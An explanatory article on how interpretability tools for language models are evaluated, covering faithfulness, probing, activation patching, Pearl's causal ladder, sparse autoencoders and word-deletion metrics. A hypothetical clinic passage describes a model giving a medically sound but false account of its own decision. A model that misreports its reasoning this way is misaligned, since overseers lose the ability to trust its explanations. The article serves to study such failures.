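# How post-hoc interpretability tools for large language models are evaluated: faithfulness, causal tests and practical use

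## What post-hoc interpretability tools are and what it means to test them

Post-hoc interpretability is the practice of explaining a machine-learning model after it has been trained. Training aims only at good predictions, and the explanation comes from a separate method applied afterwards. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that method might score the words of a prompt by importance, prompt the model to explain its answer, or search the numbers inside it for a mechanism. Testing the method means checking whether its explanation is true of the model. This is usually harder than producing the explanation, and understanding why requires a rough picture of what goes on inside the model.

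### From tokens to next-token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, and researchers call the running total at one position the residual stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. Any number or vector the model produces along the way is called an activation.

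Attention heads and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) both add vectors to the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of the information they hold to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get the vector it adds back. The numbers after the non-linear function are the neurons.

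After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities, the next token comes from those probabilities, and the whole process runs again with that token appended. Because heads and MLPs only ever add to the stream, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a sum (leaving aside a normalisation step):

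logits = (token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs) × unembedding matrix

So anyone with access to the model can calculate how much a given head directly raised or lowered the score of "Paris". This only partly explains the score, because what the head adds depends on everything that earlier layers put into the stream.

### Five kinds of tool

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) sorts more than 110 methods into five families, while *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) divides the field into four broad directions. The tools fall into five kinds when grouped by what they show the user.

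An input attribution scores each word of the input for its contribution to the output. Madsen's *New faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing* illustrates the simplest version with a short film review, "The movie was great. I really liked it." A model rates the review 94% likely to be positive. Hiding the word "The" lowers that figure to 90%, and hiding "movie" instead lowers it to 40%, so the two words score 4 and 54 points. Other methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a word's vector changes very slightly. These methods can rank the same words quite differently.

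A model can also write its own explanation. A chatbot that has just rated the review might add, "The reviewer calls the film great and liked it, so the review is positive." Chain-of-thought, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, also counts as a self-written explanation.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off the model's activations. For sentiment, they collect the activations that positive and negative sentences produce and train the classifier to tell them apart. A linear classifier does this by finding a single direction along which the two groups separate. The output is an accuracy, such as 95% at layer 10. High accuracy means the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a translation model that encodes a sentence's syntax without necessarily using it to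 translate.

Researchers also want to label the parts of a model. Single neurons are difficult to label because they seem to respond to several kinds of thing at once (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). One alternative is to label the features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a description of it. The best-known result is a feature described as "Golden Gate Bridge", which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) mentions alongside features for emotional states.

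A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example, much simpler than real circuits, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The rest of the model is irrelevant to the task.

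### Models built to be interpretable

The alternative to post-hoc tools is to design a model so that the explanation is part of how it works. Decision trees and linear regression are classic examples. For neural networks, one common design is the concept bottleneck, which *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an encoder that maps the input to human-readable concepts, followed by a predictor that maps those concepts to the output.

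Guide Labs, the company where Madsen and colleagues did their 2026 work, built an eight-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, on a looser form of the idea. The company assembled a library of over 33,000 concepts, and each of the model's logits splits exactly into one contribution per concept plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. On benchmarks the model comes within roughly 10% of the average of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead forced most of a transformer's weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This made the circuits unusually easy to read, but the models lost capability, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained a challenge.

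Steerling-8B weakens the old assumption that an interpretable language model must perform poorly. But developers still train the most capable models without regard to interpretability, and most companies choose an existing general-purpose model and think about explanations afterwards. Post-hoc tools are the only ones available for those models.

Models designed to be interpretable also need testing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody has verified it. Their example is attention weights, which researchers had treated as a built-in account of which words mattered before later studies cast doubt on that. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, explain that the weights in these older models apply to intermediate vectors, which may already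 mix information from different words. Concept models have a similar weakness, which the Steerling paper itself points out. A variable labeled "sports" may also carry hidden information about gender. Its score would then correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, but the label would still be misleading.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's main complaint is that researchers confuse two standards for explanations, either of which can be met without the other. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

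Suppose a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. In the training data, people who wrote from their phones mostly had urgent problems, so the model learned to rely on the signature "Sent from my phone." It marks a request for a repeat prescription as urgent if the signature is there, and a report of chest pain as routine if it isn't. A patient then writes, "I have had chest pain since this morning. Sent from my phone." The model marks the message urgent and, when a doctor asks why, writes that chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack. This explanation is medically sound, but it is false as an account of the model's decision, which depended on the signature.

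The doctor is worse off than with no explanation, because the answer was right and the reason sounded right, so there was no cause to look further. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a model's prediction of reoffending together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. Lyu and colleagues add that such explanations can hide a model's reliance on race or gender. Models that explain themselves are especially prone to giving convincing but unfaithful explanations. Their training uses judgements of what a good explanation looks like, made by people who cannot see the model's internals. Madsen and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that this training rewards plausibility without regard for faithfulness.

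Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation, so on some inputs it will not match what the model does. Such inputs can always be found with enough searching, so Jacovi and Goldberg see little value in refuting methods by counterexample. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask instead for measures of when a method is faithful enough to use. Faithfulness could vary by model and task, so a method might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering. It could also vary across inputs, so that an explanation is reliable for one group of similar cases and unreliable elsewhere.

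### Testing without an answer key

A graded measure still needs something to measure against, and for a real language model nobody has the true explanation. This has nothing to do with secrecy. With an open model, researchers can record every weight and every activation, and the full list of operations is already a complete causal account, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, observe. It is also useless to a reader, because it runs to billions of multiplications. A usable explanation has to leave nearly all of that out, and no reference copy of the correct short version exists. Asking people to grade explanations does not help either. If they understood the model well enough to grade, Jacovi and Goldberg note, they would have no need of the explanation. (Toy models with a mechanism that somebody wrote by hand are an exception, at the price of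 being toys.)

Every test is therefore indirect. Researchers treat the explanation as a hypothesis, work out what else would have to be true if it were correct, and check that. Sharkey and colleagues list several such checks, including whether the explanation of a component can be used to predict how the component responds to new inputs, and whether an engineer can use it to replace the component with a hand-built part that does the same job.

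The step from the check back to the explanation needs an assumption, and Jacovi and Goldberg dug three of them out of the literature, without vouching for them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

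The assumption that two models with the same outputs use the same method seems doubtful to me, even for simple arithmetic. A small transformer learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, while a person would probably just add and carry, yet both get the right sums. Researchers also choose different checks and rely on different assumptions, so their conclusions are hard to compare. Lyu and colleagues found that results from different studies were often incompatible, and Mueller and colleagues still describe most evaluations in the field as ad hoc.

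Ablation, one of two operations that recur in these tests, removes a model component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or some other neutral value. If the model then fails at a task, the component apparently mattered for that task, though the failure may also come from feeding later layers values that don't occur in normal use.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model produced on a different input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the researcher saves an activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it at the matching place while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

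Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to ablation for most purposes because it is more selective. For example, an activation may encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a place and that the place is the Colosseum. Ablation removes all three, whereas a patch from a closely matched prompt changes only what differs between the two prompts.

If the answer does flip to "Paris", the inserted activation was enough to change the output in that sentence, with that pair of landmarks. One patch is not enough evidence that the model stores the locations of landmarks at that layer, or that it looks up facts there in general. An accurate probe, a well-chosen feature label or a high attribution score also leaves open what we can conclude about the model, even though the explanation passed its test.

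## Which claims need which evidence

Whether a test result is good evidence depends on the conclusion drawn from it. A company that wants a warning when its model is about to refuse a request only needs activations that predict refusals. To prevent refusals by editing those activations, it needs evidence about what the edit does. To explain how the model comes to refuse, it needs much more evidence. A paper might describe any of these three findings as "we found the refusal direction".

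The field usually aims for a mechanistic interpretation, a detailed causal description of a model's behaviour. Reber, Garbacea and Veitch (2023) point out in *What's Your Use Case?* that people may lack the capacity or willingness to formulate one, let alone evaluate it. They therefore propose breaking this goal into constituent claims, each with its own method of evaluation, and turning the evaluation criteria into learning objectives so that data can guide the search for an interpretation. They base their taxonomy of claims on the causal hierarchy, computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of questions.

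### Pearl's ladder and a model that refuses

Pearl's hierarchy, or causal ladder, has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. A falling barometer predicts rain, which is an association. Finding out whether the needle's fall causes rain requires an intervention, such as pushing the needle down by hand, which does not bring rain. A counterfactual concerns a particular case, such as whether yesterday's picnic would have stayed dry if the air pressure had been higher. Evidence from one rung usually does not answer questions on the rung above.

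*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to language models, with refusal as the running example. Let x be a prompt, h the activations at some layer, and y the outcome (1 if the model refuses, 0 if it complies).

On the first rung, researchers run the model on many prompts, record h, and check whether it predicts refusal:

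p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations h, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may have detected something else, perhaps aggressive wording, that influences both h and the refusal.

On the second rung, they overwrite h with a chosen value h̃ and let the rest of the network run as usual. They then compare

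p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y)

where "do" means that the experimenter set the value instead of observing it. If the refusal rate changes, then intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. This still doesn't make the layer *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the model might produce the same effect. Nor does it tell them what will happen with new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

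The third rung covers questions about a single run. For example, if a model produced activations h₀ on a harmful prompt x₀ and complied, we can ask which other activations h̃ would have made it refuse.

y with h set to h̃, for the prompt x₀, written y_{h←h̃}(x₀)

An answer about one pass through the network applies only to that pass. Extending it to other prompts requires a structural model, which specifies how the variables determine one another.

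The second and third rungs are easy to confuse because a rate over many prompts doesn't show what happened on each one. Suppose a patch raises the number of refusals from 40 in 100 to 60 in 100. It may have only turned 20 compliant answers into refusals. Or it may have turned 40 compliant answers into refusals and 20 refusals into compliant answers. The average effect is the same, but anyone investigating a particular failure would want to know which one happened.

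Joshi and colleagues hold that standard activation patching reaches only the second rung. In Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals, a researcher infers the background conditions of the observed case, changes the variable, and then predicts the outcome with those conditions fixed. They say patching does only the middle step. This seems too strict for raw activations. Apart from the random choice of tokens, a network is deterministic, so a researcher can keep the prompt and the random seed, overwrite h, run the model again and see what would have happened. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

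The difficulty arises when the counterfactual is about a concept. Many vectors h̃ could represent "if the model had recognised the request as harmful", and they may lead to different outputs. The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that causal methods in general have this problem, because somebody has to define the variables before the formalism applies, and the formalism provides no way to check the definition. Researchers also have to decide what counts as y. For example, a model that answers half of a dangerous question and then adds a warning may or may not have refused. The essay recommends that researchers publish their labelling procedure and have people check samples by hand, which probably matters as much as the choice of rung.

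### Decodable and used

Joshi and colleagues use the term estimand for the exact quantity that would answer the question. They compare the estimand a claim needs with the one the method identifies. The two can differ because the evidence comes from too low a rung, or because several explanations fit the evidence equally well even when the rung is right.

Probes have the first problem. When a probe reads a concept c off the activations with high accuracy, this establishes that some classifier g exists for which

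P(g(h) = c) ≥ 1 − ε

with ε a small error rate. A paper that reports "the model uses c" needs something else, namely that the output changes when somebody changes the part of h aligned with c:

p(y | do(h_c := h̃)) ≠ p(y)

A probe may accurately predict a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property. The activations may contain information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives two other explanations for the probe's accuracy. The probe may have learned a correlate, as when it predicts a word's part of speech from how common the word is. A sufficiently flexible probe can also reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations contain no information about the property.

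Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the difference between what a probe reads and what the model uses. Their probe detects whether Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is processing a true statement. They split the activations into SAE features and ablated groups of equal size. Ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Ablating the probe-only features mainly disrupted the probe's own reading. The model did use some of the features the probe relied on, but the researchers could not identify them from the probe's weights alone.

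The size of the gap varies by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear method recovered the relation between a concept and its parent category in all four models tested, with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. In Qwen3 14B, accuracy was often reasonable, but the directions the method found had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both measures.

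A poor probe result can mislead too. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision models that count objects in a picture. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions flipped the models' answers, although probes recovered little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately, but patching had no effect. Using probe accuracy to locate the counting would therefore have led to the wrong layer.

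### Changing one property and nothing else

In causal probing, researchers intervene on a property that a probe found and check whether the model's output changes. A change is evidence about that property only if the intervention changed the property and left everything else alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines two measurable criteria for this. Completeness is how fully the intervention transforms the model's representation of the target property, and selectivity is how well it leaves other properties unchanged.

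One study tested six methods on BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. A typical sentence was "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the right verb is "locks" because "boy" is singular. The methods were meant to target the grammatical number of the subject and leave alone that of the noun just before the blank, here the plural "keys".

To score an intervention, Canby and colleagues trained a separate set of probes on separate data, in which the two properties varied independently. For an intervention meant to turn singular into plural,

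completeness = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where P̂ is the probability distribution that the scoring probe gives after the intervention, P* is the intended distribution (100% plural), and δ is a distance between 0 and 1. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.9. For selectivity, they compared the probe's output for the other noun before and after the intervention, on a scale where 1 means no change. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which they call reliability, is low if either score is low. This is deliberate. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, and it gets a reliability of zero.

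No method did well on both criteria throughout the model, and making an intervention stronger eventually reduced its selectivity. The table gives scores for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other side of linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
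| FGSM | Follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases what linear classifiers can read | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The gradient-based methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep ranked first only in the last three layers. The erasure methods did badly nearly everywhere, and Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is erasure itself. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a normal sentence, but every English subject has grammatical number, so an activation with number erased corresponds to no possible input.

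These scores affect how to read a causal probing result. If an intervention is incomplete, the model may keep using what is left of the property, and researchers will underestimate how much the property matters. If it is unselective, they may attribute an effect to the property when damage to something else caused it. BERT's original accuracy on the verbs was 98.6%, and AlterRep reduced it to almost zero at most settings, which is consistent with BERT choosing the verb based on whether the subject is singular or plural.

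However, the scores still come from probes. A completeness of 1.00 means that a probe now classifies the activation as "plural", but BERT's later layers might use the activation differently. The experiments also cover only one small model and two properties with two values each.

### Control and representation

A steering vector v is a direction that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour such as politeness or refusal. A successful experiment establishes that

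p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α

where α is the strength of the push. This is second-rung evidence, and it justifies saying that v controls the behaviour. Papers often go on to say that the model represents politeness along v. That would mean that v corresponds to a variable the model itself computes and acts on when nobody is steering. Joshi and colleagues list several ways for this to be false: v may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and the push may exploit a shortcut that the model's normal computation doesn't take.

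An intervention can succeed through a route the model was not using. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-number example about patching along a direction, but the same worry applies to steering. Suppose the activation consists of three numbers, and the rest of the model adds the second and the third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. Input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. The first number differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is zero for both inputs. The difference in output therefore comes entirely from the third.

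We now patch from A into B along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0, 1), and its projection onto v is (1, 1, 0). Adding this to B gives (1, 1, 0), for which the output is 1, the same as for A. By the usual standard the patch is a complete success, but the third number is still zero. The patch read a signal from the first number, which has no effect on the output, and wrote it into the second, which the model wasn't using.

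Patching the numbers one at a time would reveal the problem. Copying only the first from A gives an output of 0, copying only the second also gives 0, and copying only the third gives 1. This check is much harder in a real model, which has thousands of unlabelled dimensions. Researchers dispute how often actual patches fail this way. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* cites a reply that attributes the reported failures to artefacts of the experiments.

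Before concluding that v represents a concept as well as controlling behaviour, Joshi and colleagues would want to see that v works on other kinds of prompt, affects that concept and little else, and combines as expected with other changes to the model. Claims about circuits need similar extra evidence, because a patch that is enough to change a behaviour may involve components that the behaviour doesn't need.

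### What a sparse autoencoder identifies

The training of an SAE looks for an encoder φ and a decoder ψ that make this quantity small, averaged over many activations a:

‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

The first term measures how badly the SAE reproduces the activation, and the second penalises it for using many features at once, with λ setting the balance. The result is therefore a set of features that reproduces activations well and sparsely. To say that these are the concepts in the model, one would need

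φ(a) = PDc

where c lists the concepts' true values, D may rescale them and P may change their order. In other words, each feature would have to match exactly one concept.

The training objective does not guarantee this. Blending the features in any reversible way leaves the reconstruction unchanged if the decoder undoes the blending. The sparsity penalty rules out many of these alternatives, but different dictionaries can still score about equally well. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, one solution has separate features for speech and music, while an equally good solution spreads both over several features. The data also impose a limit, because if sentiment and topic always change together in the training text, nothing in that text can separate them.

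Even if somebody solved this problem and proved that a feature was the only possible answer, we still would not know whether the model computes with it. The features come from observed activations, which are first-rung evidence, so answering that question would require an intervention.

In a survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues list three grades of evidence for each of four kinds of claim about a feature. The table gives the weakest and strongest grades for each claim.

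| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The feature's description is right | A label that fits selected passages where the feature is active | The description survives near-misses and counterexamples, and tells the feature apart from similar ones |
| The feature predicts something | A correlation in the training data | Success on new kinds of data, with fair comparisons and checks for confounding |
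| The feature has a role in the mechanism | Activity alongside the behaviour, or an edit without proper controls | Matched changes of meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
| The feature can control a task | A few successful examples | Comparison with rival methods, and checks on side effects and persistence |

Controls for reconstruction error are necessary because an SAE never reproduces an activation perfectly, so replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction may change the model's behaviour before anybody edits a feature. A feature can also meet the standard in the last row and fail the one in the row above, so a company might have good reason to use it for control while knowing that the mechanistic explanation of it is wrong.

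### How often the claims outrun the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot survey of 186 claims in 50 papers. They placed each claim on the ladder twice, once for the method behind it and once for its wording. Linear probing counts as rung 1, and ablation, patching and steering count as rung 2. For the wording, "is decodable from" counts as rung 1, "mediates" as rung 2, and "encodes", "represents" and "*the* circuit" as rung 3. They recorded a gap wherever the wording was on a higher rung than the method.

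Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 86 (46.5%) had no gap, 76 (41.1%) had a gap of one rung and 23 (12.4%) had a gap of two. By this measure, 53.5% of the claims were stronger than their evidence, with a confidence interval from about 44% to 63%. A typical one-rung gap came from calling a patching result "the circuit", and a typical two-rung gap came from using "encodes" to describe a probing result. The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts does not explain the pattern.

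A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did most of the annotation. It read the papers, extracted the claims and assigned the rungs. People defined the rungs, reviewed the reasoning for five calibration papers, and arranged for 43 claims to be checked against the original papers. Of those claims, 84% needed no correction. Seven models then classified all 186 claims again using the same codebook. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, which was below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven models classified the wording the same way for only 34.4% of the claims.

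The headline figure also depends on the annotator. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in only 41.9% of the claims with a fixed prompt, and the other models ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Even agreement between the models could reflect shared training, since they were all probably trained on much of the same interpretability literature.

It is also debatable whether "encodes" belongs on rung 3, because many researchers use it to mean only "is decodable from". The paper's codebook puts "encodes" on rung 3, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on rung 1. An author who followed the checklist when reporting a probe would therefore get a two-rung gap in the survey. Hedges also don't affect the coding, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". Removing the 12 gaps that rest only on "the" or on a conventional verb lowers the rate to 47.0%.

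"About half" thus fairly summarizes how the papers can be read, but as Joshi and colleagues themselves warn, it should not be taken as the share of findings that are wrong. One of their calibration papers had a gap because of phrases such as "fully reverse-engineering", even though several groups had independently replicated its results.

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten papers state the assumptions under which their causal claims would follow. None had a section for this. Five presented a score, such as the effect of an ablation, as causal support without separating it from those assumptions, and three more did so in part. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no such section, but the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely show whether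 a paper had one. As in the pilot survey, the papers were not a random sample.

Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions and, for each one, either test it or say what finding would count against it. One assumption behind activation patching is that the patch does not open a route the model normally leaves unused. This assumption fails in the three-number example.

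## Testing explanations that score the input words

Researchers usually test input attributions by deleting words. They run the model on the full text and record the probability of its answer. Then they rank the words by score, delete the top ones (say the highest 20%), run the model again and measure how far the probability of that answer falls. If the method picked the words that mattered, the probability should fall a lot.

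DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, made two scores out of this idea. For a text x and a set of chosen words r,

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

where p is the probability of the answer the model gave to the full text. Suppose a model rates a film review 90% likely to be positive. With the chosen words deleted, the probability is 0.30, and with only those words left, it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. High comprehensiveness is good, because the model's confidence depended on the chosen words. Low sufficiency is good, because those words alone nearly reproduce the original answer.

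Confusingly, a lower "sufficiency" score means the words are more sufficient, and some papers reverse the direction. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), for example, treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as better, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check the formulas.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores can disagree when a text is repetitive. In "The movie was great. I really liked it," an attribution that picks only "great" may do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, because "liked" still shows that the review is positive after "great" is removed. Large language models can also write plausible text from what they learned in training, which *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* gives as the reason its comprehensiveness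 scores stayed within a limited range.

Both scores depend on how many words the researcher deletes, so DeYoung and colleagues average them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also report the scores for random rankings. On a fact-checking dataset, ranking words by attention weights gave a comprehensiveness of 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random rankings. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the text, reached 0.212.

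Erasure is still a standard test. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies it to models that read both images and text, deleting parts of the input in up to 20 steps, from highest-scoring to lowest. It also starts from a fully erased input and restores the highest-scoring parts first.

### Deleted text is unfamiliar text

The main objection to deleting words is that the resulting text is unlike anything the model saw in training. If the probability drops sharply, the deleted words may have been important, or the model may handle broken text badly.

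Removing parts of an input can lower a model's accuracy because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a neutral value. The accuracy of a network trained on normal images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the altered images were unfamiliar to it.

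Hooker and colleagues' solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch, and measures their accuracy. A better attribution method should make accuracy fall more steeply. They tested this on artificial data with 16 input values, only four of which carried information, using the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless values on top. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until the useless values were gone. On real images, the basic attribution methods they tried, including plain gradients, did no better than random rankings.

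But ROAR tests a different network from the one the attribution explains. In the clinic example, the model sorted messages by the signature "Sent from my phone." If researchers removed the signature from all the messages and retrained, the new model would probably learn to use the symptoms, and its accuracy might hardly change. The attribution would then score poorly on ROAR even though it had correctly picked out the signature. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide a drop in accuracy, and suggest looking for sudden falls as more of the input is removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a further bias, in favour of blurry attributions. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. In the original study, Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, which would be hard to repeat with a large language model.

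Soft perturbation avoids retraining. In Zhao and Shan's 2024 version, each word's attribution score, from 0 to 1, is the probability that the word keeps its vector. A word with a score of 0.8 therefore has a 20% chance of having its vector set to zero. Soft-NS, the counterpart of sufficiency, measures how close the model's output then stays to the original. Soft-NC, the counterpart of comprehensiveness, reverses the probabilities, so that high-scoring words usually have their vectors set to zero, and measures how far the output moves. Higher is better for both. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) replaced the deletion scores with soft ones in *EvalxNLP*, a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, arguing that removing words completely gives inaccurate measurements.

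It's not obvious that this solves the problem. Every sample still contains words with their vectors zeroed out, which doesn't happen in normal text.

### Scores that rise with the number of words kept

Soft perturbation also introduced a new bias. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the average attribution score determines how many words are kept. A method that gives every word a high score keeps most of the text, so the output stays close to the original and Soft-NS is high whether or not the method found the right words.

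They demonstrated this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long film reviews. The table shows some of the methods, including their own, Grad-ELLM.

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second only to Grad-ELLM, which also kept far more words than the other real methods.

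To correct this, Huang and Chan make every method keep the same expected share of words, π. They raise each score to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average score is π. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 average 0.6. Squaring them gives 0.64, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.16, which average 0.4. The ranking is unchanged, but the method now keeps 40% of the words on average. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

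After the correction, random scores came last on average for sufficiency with both models tested, Llama and Mistral. But for comprehensiveness, they beat three of the eight real methods with one model and two with the other, and they came first with one of the models on a set of short film reviews. Most methods did better than random only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

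Grad-ELLM had the best average on corrected comprehensiveness, but its designers also designed the metric, and they say Grad-ELLM may do less well on tests that depend only on ranking. The uncorrected scores are still used: *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) includes them in its evidence that a new method is the most faithful, though it reports the same ranking under several other tests, including retraining.

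### Comparing the chosen words with random ones

Infilling replaces the unwanted words instead of leaving gaps, to avoid unfamiliar text. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) takes the replacements from other examples in the same dataset and filters out words that would give away the answer. The result keeps its normal length but doesn't read like normal English. For example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an".

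They combine this with a comparison against chance. Suppose an attribution method chose "gorgeous" and "seductive". ICE keeps those words, deletes or replaces the rest, and calculates how much of the original signal survives:

(p(kept words) − p(empty input)) / (p(full text) − p(empty input))

In this example, the model's probability for "positive" is 0.78 on the full text, 0.50 on an empty input and 0.72 on the two words alone, so the two words retain 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the signal. ICE then repeats the calculation for 50 random word sets of the same size. If the two chosen words beat 46 of these sets, the win rate is 92%. With infilling instead of deletion, the same two words retain 39% of the signal, and the win rate drops to 68%.

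Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, always keeping the top 20% of tokens. They used both attention and gradient attributions, giving 56 combinations for the deletion test. In 18 of these, 14 of them using gradients, the win rate was below 50%, meaning the "important" words did worse than random ones. In some of the worst cases, gradients gave the top score to the "a" at the start of a sentence and ignored the adjectives. However, nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the paper's confidence intervals for other results extend up to 5.5 points either side, so those nine are probably better described as no different from chance.

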